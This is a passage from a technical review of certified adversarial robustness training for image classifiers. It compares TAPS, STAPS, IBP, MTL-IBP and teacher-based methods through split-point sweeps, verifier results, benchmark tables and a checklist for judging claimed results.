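Mao and colleagues suggest that at the large radius, the IBP term starts to dominate training and the optimization becomes harder. They tested the second idea by measuring networks' TAPS accuracy at split points other than the one used in training. This is possible because the split affects only how training computes the loss, so any network can be evaluated at any split. If training succeeds, the network trained at a given split should have the highest TAPS accuracy at that split.

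On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the network trained with a given split had the highest TAPS accuracy at that split. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network trained with one attacked layer had the highest TAPS accuracy at every split tested. Training with one attacked layer therefore produced weights that withstand a four-layer latent attack better than those produced by training against that attack.

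The training loss also contains the IBP loss, so training doesn't optimize exactly TAPS accuracy. This probably doesn't weaken the argument, because the network with one attacked layer probably also has a lower IBP loss than those with two or more, given that IBP certifies more images for it.

The random seed is a more serious problem. The published network with one attacked layer withstood attacks on 35.29% of test images, only four images in 10,000 more than the network with six attacked layers. The mean over the three repeats was 34.75%, lower than the 35.25% for six layers and about level with the 34.78% for four. If the cross-split comparison used the published network, part of its lead could be due to the seed. The evidence of failed optimization is reasonably strong for two and three attacked layers, and weak for four and six.

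The experiment does not test whether the IBP term dominates, and the certification results give mixed evidence. From two attacked layers to six, the share certified by IBP alone stays between 28.8% and 30.0%, as expected if the IBP term controlled the intervals regardless of where the network is split. At 2/255, by contrast, that share kept falling until the fifth layer. A dominant IBP term should also make the accuracies resemble those of IBP training, but with two attacked layers the network has lower standard and certified accuracy than the IBP-trained one.

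A direct test would vary the weight $w$ at each split point, but the TAPS paper varies $w$ only with one attacked layer. The gradient connector might also contribute, because it ignores how one neuron's bounds affect another neuron's latent value, and the ignored effects could grow as the attack passes through more layers.

### MNIST and TinyImageNet

The MNIST sweep shows that the interval gap can have little effect on a complete verifier's results. "IBP alone" is again the share that IBP certifies on its own.

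| ReLU layers attacked | 0.1: standard (%) | 0.1: certified (%) | 0.1: IBP alone (%) | 0.3: standard (%) | 0.3: certified (%) | 0.3: IBP alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.87 | 98.13 | 97.83 | 97.60 | 93.15 | 93.08 |
| 1 | 99.06 | 98.31 | 96.27 | 97.94 | 93.62 | 92.76 |
| 2 | 99.16 | 98.25 | 87.82 | 98.16 | 93.55 | 91.85 |
| 3 | 99.19 | 98.39 | 62.83 | 98.63 | 93.03 | 89.40 |
| 4 | 99.28 | 98.03 | 4.75 | 98.70 | 93.44 | 89.52 |
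| 5 | 99.22 | 98.17 | 9.76 | 98.63 | 93.26 | 89.15 |
| 6 | 99.09 | 98.27 | 81.89 | 98.88 | 92.70 | 85.03 |

At a radius of 0.1 with four attacked layers, IBP certifies fewer than 5% of the images, while the complete verifier certifies 98%. With six attacked layers, IBP certifies 82%, and the reason for the increase is not obvious. The complete verifier's certified accuracies differ by at most 0.36 points across the sweep. Three repeats with the published setting of three attacked layers gave 98.28 ± 0.10%, so the sweep cannot distinguish three attacked layers from one, two or six.

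At a perturbation radius of 0.3, standard accuracy rises by 1.3 points as the number of attacked layers increases from zero to six, while certified accuracy is highest with one. Repeated runs with one attacked layer averaged 97.96% standard and 93.57% certified accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.02 points. Two attacked layers gave almost the same certified accuracy and 0.2 points more standard accuracy, so two is arguably the better choice. Four lowered certified accuracy by about 0.1 points and raised standard accuracy by 0.7 points.

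If we pick the split with the highest certified accuracy, we miss such options. Kaulen and colleagues argue that certified training methods should be compared by their Pareto fronts, which contain the settings for which no other setting is at least as good on both standard and certified accuracy and better on one. If we take the sweeps at face value, the front consists of the settings with five and six attacked layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one and six at 8/255, and one, two, four and six on MNIST at 0.3. Attacking every layer is thus a reasonable choice in all three cases for someone who values standard accuracy.

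On TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues tried only one and two attacked layers, but did so for both TAPS and STAPS.

| Method | ReLU layers attacked | Standard (%) | Certified (%) | Training (hours) | Certification (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPS | 1 | 28.34 | 20.82 | 85 | 6.5 |
| TAPS | 2 | 27.02 | 20.84 | 262 | 9.0 |
| STAPS | 1 | 28.75 | 22.04 | 97 | 10.0 |
| STAPS | 2 | 28.98 | 22.16 | 239 | 9.8 |

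Adding a second attacked layer changes certified accuracy by 0.02 points for TAPS and 0.12 for STAPS. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviations that *CTBENCH* reports for the two methods, 0.22 and 0.25. For TAPS, the second layer also lowers standard accuracy by 1.3 points and triples the training time to 11 days, because each image needs 199 latent attacks.

This is the only sweep for STAPS in the TAPS paper. Mao and colleagues did not tune the split point for either method in *CTBENCH*. With their other changes, STAPS reached 30.63% standard and 22.31% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, slightly better than the original run with two attacked layers.

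### A procedure

TAPS accuracy can reveal failed training, but it is not enough to choose the split point. Scoring each network at its own split favours large attacked segments, because the estimate falls as the attack covers more layers. With the same weights, the example network counts as not robust at split points of 0 and 1 but as robust at 2. Scoring all networks at one common split favours the network trained at that split, as the cross-split results at 2/255 show.

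A practical search could run as follows:

1. Start with one attacked ReLU layer, the default in the TAPS paper, and tune the other settings there. Training is usually fastest at this split.
2. At a small radius, try large attacked segments next, such as all ReLU layers but one, since the second layer alone may show no gain. At a large radius, keep one attacked layer unless there is time to repeat runs.
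3. Train one network with every layer attacked, to check whether the latent region helps at all.
4. Compute TAPS accuracy for every network at every split point in the search, with the same attack strength and on held-out images. If a network does clearly worse at its own split than one trained elsewhere, its training has probably failed.
5. Run a complete verifier on a few hundred held-out images for each remaining network, and compare both standard and certified accuracy.
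6. Repeat the best candidates with other seeds if they differ by less than about half a point.

The search should stop enlarging the attacked segment when verification becomes too slow. The number of undecided images, which is the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, predicts verification time better than the interval gap does. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with five attacked layers, 144 images were undecided. If each took the full 1,000 seconds that *CTBENCH* allows, they would account for 40 of the 46 hours that certification took. By the same estimate, going from one attacked layer to six on MNIST at 0.3 would raise the time spent on undecided images from 11 hours to 67.

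### What the sweeps leave out

All of these sweeps use one seven-layer convolutional network. *CTBENCH* also compares methods on a five-layer network, but only IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. In the tightness paper, Mao and colleagues doubled the width of the seven-layer network and gained 0.3 to 1.2 points of certified accuracy at 2/255, but for IBP, SABR and IBP-R. It is unknown whether a wider network needs a different split.

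In residual networks, some connections skip layers. Splitting the network inside a skipped stretch would produce one box for the main path and another for the skip connection, and the attack could then combine values from the two boxes that no single input produces together. Splitting between these stretches avoids the problem but leaves fewer possible split points.

The TAPS experiments also keep the split fixed once the latent attack begins. COLT moves its split during training, but it freezes the layers before it. A method that trains all layers jointly could start with one attacked layer and add more later. This seems most worth trying at 8/255, where training with two or three attacked layers from the start seems to miss better weights that training with one attacked layer can reach.

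## Certifying the trained network and comparing it with other methods

TAPS accuracy is useful for choosing a network, but only a verifier can prove robustness. The verifier checks the trained network one image at a time.

### Cheap bounds first, then branch and bound

Mao and colleagues certified the TAPS and STAPS networks with three verifiers. Each one received only the images that the previous ones had failed to certify:

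1. IBP certifies the image if its upper bound on every logit difference is negative.
2. CROWN-IBP keeps the interval bounds for the inner layers but encloses each ambiguous ReLU between two straight lines. It then expresses the logit differences in terms of the input, which lets opposite effects cancel.
3. MN-BaB, a complete verifier, splits the remaining problems into cases.

Misclassified images don't need to be run through a verifier, since the unperturbed image is already a counterexample. Batch normalization must use fixed statistics during certification, or an image's result would depend on the other images in its batch. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues compute these statistics over the whole training set after training.

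The example network shows why splitting into cases helps. Let $a=z_1+z_2-2$ and $b=z_1-z_2$ be the inputs to the second pair of ReLUs. IBP bounds both between −2 and 2, so CROWN-IBP uses the upper lines $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)\le0.5a+1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)\le0.5b+1$. This gives

$$d\le 2(0.5a+1)+(0.5b+1)-3.5=a+0.5b-0.5$$

In terms of the input, $a=2x_1-2$ and $b=2x_2$, so neither can exceed 1, and the bound on $d$ is $+1.0$. This is tighter than IBP's $+2.5$ but still doesn't certify robustness.

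Branch and bound picks an ambiguous ReLU and treats its "on" and "off" cases separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no enclosing lines.

| Case | Upper bound on $d$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No split | +1.0 | split on $a$ |
| $a\le0$ | −2.0 | proved |
| $a\ge0$ | 0.0 | split on $b$ |
| $a\ge0$, $b\le0$ | −1.5 | proved |
| $a\ge0$, $b\ge0$ | −0.5 | proved |

Every permitted input falls into one of the three proved cases, so the image is certified. Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. If the verifier had first narrowed $a$ and $b$ to their true range of −1 to 1, it would have reached −0.5 without splitting. MN-BaB tightens its bounds with constraints that link several neurons. Each split can still double the number of cases, so MN-BaB works best on networks with few ambiguous ReLUs.

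The next table shows how many images each verifier certifies on the *CTBENCH* networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, on the assumption that CROWN-IBP certifies every image that IBP does.

| Training | Certified by IBP (%) | By CROWN-IBP (%) | By MN-BaB (%) | Images left for MN-BaB | Undecided at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 1,292 | 11 |
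| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 2,430 | 135 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 3,307 | 195 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 4,613 | 188 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 5,551 | 328 |

Interval bounds alone certify almost nothing on the STAPS and MTL-IBP networks, which have the highest certified accuracy once MN-BaB has finished.

### Timeouts, guarantees and cost

MN-BaB stops when it proves every case, finds a counterexample, or reaches the time limit, which is 1,000 seconds per image in *CTBENCH*. A timeout counts as not certified, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of robust images. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For the TAPS network in the table, the true share lies between 61.27% and 62.62%.

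A stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound. For the TAPS paper, Mao and colleagues ran PGD with five restarts of 200 steps each, then used MN-BaB to search for adversarial examples for up to 1,000 seconds.

The unsound training loss does not weaken any of these proofs, because the verifier never uses it.

The guarantee covers only the chosen ball, and Mao and colleagues note that real-world robustness may involve much more complex perturbations. On a new, unlabeled image, a verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, but not that the prediction is correct.

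Certifying all 10,000 test images of one dataset took the following numbers of hours on a single GPU.

| Data and radius | TAPS, 2023 | STAPS, 2023 | IBP, re-run | TAPS, re-run | STAPS, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 12 | 35 | 8.9 | 13 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46 | 111 | 36 | 31 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.5 | 22 | 5.3 | 11 | 12 |
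| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 7.2 |

The re-runs are from *CTBENCH* and used different GPUs, so only columns from the same source are comparable. STAPS is the slowest at 2/255 in both sources, as expected from the number of images it leaves for MN-BaB. Timeouts do not account for all of the time, since the IBP network took 36 hours at 2/255 with only 11 undecided images. MN-BaB must have spent most of those hours on images it eventually settled.

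### The comparison in 2023

In the TAPS paper, Mao and colleagues compared their results with figures from earlier publications. Each entry gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 99.2 / 97.1 | 97.3 / 85.7 | 78.4 / 60.5 | 51.7 / 27.5 | – |
| IBP | 98.84 / 97.95 | 97.67 / 93.10 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 25.92 / 17.87 |
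| SortNet | 99.01 / 98.14 | 98.46 / 93.40 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |
| IBP-R | – | – | 78.19 / 61.97 | 51.43 / 27.87 | – |
| SABR | 99.23 / 98.22 | 98.75 / 93.40 | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 28.85 / 20.46 |
| TAPS | 99.19 / 98.39 | 97.94 / 93.62 | 75.09 / 61.56 | 49.76 / 35.10 | 28.34 / 20.82 |
| STAPS | 99.15 / 98.37 | 98.53 / 93.51 | 79.76 / 62.98 | 52.82 / 34.65 | 28.98 / 22.16 |

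TAPS had the highest certified accuracy on both MNIST settings, and STAPS had the highest on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. Most of the leads were small. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, STAPS certified 14 more images in 10,000 than SABR, while TAPS was behind both SABR and IBP-R in standard and certified accuracy. The clearest gain was on TinyImageNet, where STAPS's certified accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher than SABR's.

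TAPS had higher certified accuracy than COLT in all four settings where both were tested, and Mao and colleagues take this as evidence for joint training. But COLT's figures come from a smaller network and a less thorough verifier. At 2/255, TAPS leads by about one point, and COLT's standard accuracy is three points higher. At 8/255, TAPS leads by 7.6 points, though COLT's smaller network could account for part of that.

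At 8/255, SortNet reached 40.39% certified accuracy, more than five points ahead of every other method. It uses a different kind of network, whose neurons ensure that no logit can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. One forward pass therefore proves robustness if the correct class's logit leads every other by more than $2\epsilon$. This restriction seems to reduce accuracy at small radii, where SortNet was well behind STAPS.

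SortNet still leads at this radius. The newer methods discussed below reach about 35% to 36%, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* raises the possibility that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations there.

### How much of the advantage survives equal tuning

Figures from separate papers also reflect differences in code, training schedule, verifier and tuning effort. For *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues trained, tuned and certified six methods with the same code, which removed most of these differences. The first table gives certified accuracy in percent, listing the published figure first and the re-run figure second.

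| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 97.95 / 98.26 | 93.10 / 93.80 | 52.85 / 55.99 | 34.97 / 35.28 | 17.87 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.76 / 98.21 | 92.98 / 93.90 | 53.97 / 57.11 | 33.38 / 32.59 | 17.93 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 98.22 / 98.40 | 93.40 / 93.68 | 62.84 / 63.61 | 35.13 / 35.34 | 20.46 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 98.39 / 98.52 | 93.62 / 93.95 | 61.56 / 61.27 | 35.10 / 35.25 | 20.82 / 21.58 |
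| STAPS | 98.37 / 98.47 | 93.51 / 93.64 | 62.98 / 64.21 | 34.65 / 35.11 | 22.16 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.38 / 98.37 | 93.62 / 93.90 | 63.24 / 64.41 | 35.44 / 35.41 | 26.09 / 27.73 |

The second table gives the standard accuracy of the same networks.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.84 / 98.87 | 97.67 / 98.54 | 66.84 / 67.49 | 48.94 / 48.51 | 25.92 / 26.77 |
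| CROWN-IBP | 98.83 / 98.94 | 98.18 / 98.48 | 71.52 / 67.60 | 46.29 / 48.25 | 25.62 / 28.44 |
| SABR | 99.23 / 99.08 | 98.75 / 98.66 | 79.24 / 77.86 | 52.38 / 52.71 | 28.85 / 30.58 |
| TAPS | 99.19 / 99.16 | 97.94 / 98.56 | 75.09 / 74.44 | 49.76 / 49.96 | 28.34 / 28.64 |
| STAPS | 99.15 / 99.11 | 98.53 / 98.74 | 79.76 / 77.05 | 52.82 / 51.49 | 28.98 / 30.63 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.25 / 99.18 | 98.80 / 98.74 | 80.11 / 78.82 | 53.35 / 54.28 | 37.56 / 35.97 |

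Certified accuracy rose in 26 of the 30 cases, and the two older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, gained the most in four of the five settings. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP's certified accuracy rose from 93.10% to 93.18% with the new code and old training settings, and to 93.80% after tuning. Much of the earlier gap between IBP and its successors therefore came from poor tuning of IBP.

The next table gives the lead of TAPS and STAPS over IBP in percentage points of certified accuracy. Its re-run figures are differences between means over three seeds.

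| Data and radius | TAPS, published | TAPS, re-run | STAPS, published | STAPS, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.41 | −0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.71 | 6.05 | 10.13 | 8.64 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.13 | −0.10 | −0.32 | 0.33 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.95 | 1.67 | 4.29 | 2.16 |

At 2/255, TAPS keeps about 70% of its published lead and STAPS about 85%. On TinyImageNet, both keep roughly half. At the two large radii, MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, neither keeps a clear lead, though STAPS's standard accuracy is still 2.7 points higher than IBP's at 8/255.

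Implementation can matter more than the choice of method. Mao and colleagues trained a five-layer network with their own code and with De Palma and colleagues' code, using the same settings. Judging by the accuracies, the data were MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.3. IBP's certified accuracy was 92.88% with one codebase and 81.81% with the other. Within the *CTBENCH* code, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP were within 0.4 points of each other, with IBP ahead.

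The six methods also succeed and fail on largely the same images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, all six networks certified 4,311 of the 10,000 test images, and none certified another 2,350. If their failures were independent, those counts would be about 507 and 35. The methods therefore differ only on the remaining third of the test set.

### One coefficient instead of a split

MTL-IBP attacks the input, computes the IBP loss for the whole ball, and adds the two with a fixed weight:

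$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MTL\text{-}IBP}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PGD}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

MTL-IBP has no split point, latent attack or gradient connector. In the example network, a perfect attack gives $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PGD}}=0.47$ and IBP gives 2.58, so combining them with a weight of $\alpha=0.24$ on the IBP loss gives 0.97, the same loss as TAPS with a perfect latent attack. The gradients still differ, because MTL-IBP always penalizes the intervals through the whole network.

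The tuned coefficients in *CTBENCH* are 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, which also suggests that large radii need more interval regularization. MTL-IBP has other settings too. At 2/255, for example, its attack searches a ball of twice the target radius.

Averaged over three seeds, the certified accuracies of MTL-IBP and STAPS are nearly equal at 2/255 (64.00% and 63.96%), but MTL-IBP has two points more standard accuracy. The same is true at 8/255, where MTL-IBP has 35.23% certified accuracy and STAPS 35.32%. TAPS is ahead by 0.19 points on MNIST at 0.1. At 2/255, MTL-IBP trained in 10 hours, STAPS in 13 and TAPS in 31.

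The largest difference is on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP certified 27.49% and STAPS 22.03%. Some of that gap may again come from tuning. SABR certified only 20.96% on this dataset in *CTBENCH*, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports a mean of 26.46% for SABR over four runs, close to its 26.37% for MTL-IBP. If better settings can add five points to SABR's result, they might also add several to that of STAPS, which uses the same small input box as SABR. I know of no published run that tests this.

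### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a second network that is accurate but hard to certify because it was adversarially trained. Both train a student with the same architecture to imitate the teacher, while an interval term keeps the student certifiable.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, from February 2026, introduced CC-Dist. It compares the two networks at the features, the values just before the last linear layer. Let $h^t$ be the teacher's features for the unperturbed image, $h(x_{\mathrm{adv}})$ the student's features at an attack point, and $\underline h$ and $\overline h$ the student's IBP bounds. CC-Dist moves the bounds towards the attack point,

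$$\underline h_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,h(x_{\mathrm{adv}})+\alpha\,\underline h,\qquad \overline h_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,h(x_{\mathrm{adv}})+\alpha\,\overline h$$

and penalizes the larger squared distance to the teacher for each feature:

$$\mathcal{R}=\sum_i\max\big\{(\underline h_{\alpha,i}-h^t_i)^2,\ (\overline h_{\alpha,i}-h^t_i)^2\big\}$$

Training adds this penalty to CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that averages the logit differences instead of the losses.

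AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced in June 2026, compares class probabilities instead. With $p_t$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_s$ for the student's, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AD\text{-}CERT}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(x)\,\|\,p_s(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

This is MTL-IBP with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label in the attack term. With ordinary labels, the attack loss keeps falling however far the correct class's logit leads the others. The teacher's probabilities make the loss lowest at a finite lead. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and a wrong class 0.1, the best lead over that wrong class is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

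The next table compares these methods with the earlier ones, again listing standard accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent. The first three rows are means over three seeds from *CTBENCH*, the CC-Dist row gives means over six runs, and the AD-CERT row gives the single value reported for each accuracy in its main comparison.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
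|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPS | 99.20 / 98.50 | 98.58 / 93.90 | 74.76 / 61.37 | 49.82 / 34.89 | 28.59 / 21.54 |
| STAPS | 99.15 / 98.38 | 98.69 / 93.60 | 76.88 / 63.96 | 51.46 / 35.32 | 30.25 / 22.03 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.16 / 98.31 | 98.75 / 93.82 | 78.91 / 64.00 | 53.72 / 35.23 | 35.97 / 27.49 |
| CC-Dist | – | – | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 99.25 / 98.53 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

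A teacher mainly improves standard accuracy. CC-Dist's is almost five points higher than STAPS's at 2/255 and almost 14 points higher on TinyImageNet. Certified accuracy rises much less. On MNIST, AD-CERT leads the best TAPS run in *CTBENCH* by one image at a radius of 0.1 and three images at 0.3.

Melis and colleagues also compared the two teacher methods using AD-CERT's settings for both. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% and CC-Dist 59.80%. With its own settings and teachers, CC-Dist averaged 64.43%, which narrows the gap from 5.4 points to less than one. The comparison is not a fair test because the shared settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could help CC-Dist.

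These results provide little evidence about the effect of splitting a network, because a teacher also helps other methods. At 2/255, adding a teacher raised SABR's mean certified accuracy from 63.54% to 64.33% and MTL-IBP's from 63.21% to 64.09%. The paper did not test a teacher with TAPS or STAPS, although its approach should in principle work with any certified training method.

### Comparing trade-offs instead of single results

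Every method in these tables can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single pair of figures shows only one of its possible results. For example, the published STAPS network at 2/255 has 79.76% standard and 62.98% certified accuracy. The re-run has lower standard accuracy (77.05%) but higher certified accuracy (64.21%), so it is better only if certified accuracy matters more to the reader.

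Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare whole Pareto fronts. They give each method the same search budget and combine the results of three searches with different seeds. They conclude that recent progress is smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially at large radii, and that no method is best everywhere. SABR tends to do better where standard accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy is high. They did not tune TAPS or STAPS, so it is unclear where either would fall on such a front.

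### Precision or simplicity

The argument for splitting the network is that it better estimates the quantity that training is supposed to minimize, at least on networks small enough to solve exactly. The resulting networks are also relatively easy to certify. At 2/255, the TAPS network has 74.44% standard accuracy and 50.14% certified accuracy when the only verifiers are IBP and CROWN-IBP, while the MTL-IBP network has 78.82% and 23.31%. This is an advantage for someone who has to certify many inputs quickly. It may not require a split, though, because a larger $\alpha$ would presumably make MTL-IBP's networks easier to certify too.

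The argument for a single coefficient is that the extra precision has not led to better networks. MTL-IBP matches or beats STAPS in most settings, trains faster, and has fewer parts that can go wrong. De Palma and colleagues think such losses succeed because one coefficient moves them continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss. A split point can only move in whole layers. AD-CERT suggests that this property isn't strictly necessary, since its attack term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

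On current evidence, MTL-IBP is the better first choice for a new project, with a teacher if standard accuracy matters. TAPS remains competitive on MNIST and is worth trying when verification time is short. The evidence against STAPS is weakest on TinyImageNet, where the SABR results suggest that its settings were far from optimal.

### A checklist for reading a claimed result

1. Check that the compared networks have the same architecture.
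2. Check the verifier and its time limit. Two complete verifiers, MN-BaB and OVAL, disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, but replacing a complete verifier with CROWN-IBP would halve the certified accuracy of STAPS.
3. Check which images the figure covers. A CC-Dist network certified 32.6% of the first 500 TinyImageNet test images, while the mean over the full test set was 27.61%.
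4. Find out whether the settings were chosen on separate validation images, and whether the baselines received as much tuning as the new method.
5. Look for the mean and spread of repeated runs, not the best of several seeds. Even without any variation between seeds, a figure near 64% has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of 10,000 test images.
6. Read standard and certified accuracy together. If one rises while the other falls, the method may only have moved along its existing trade-off.
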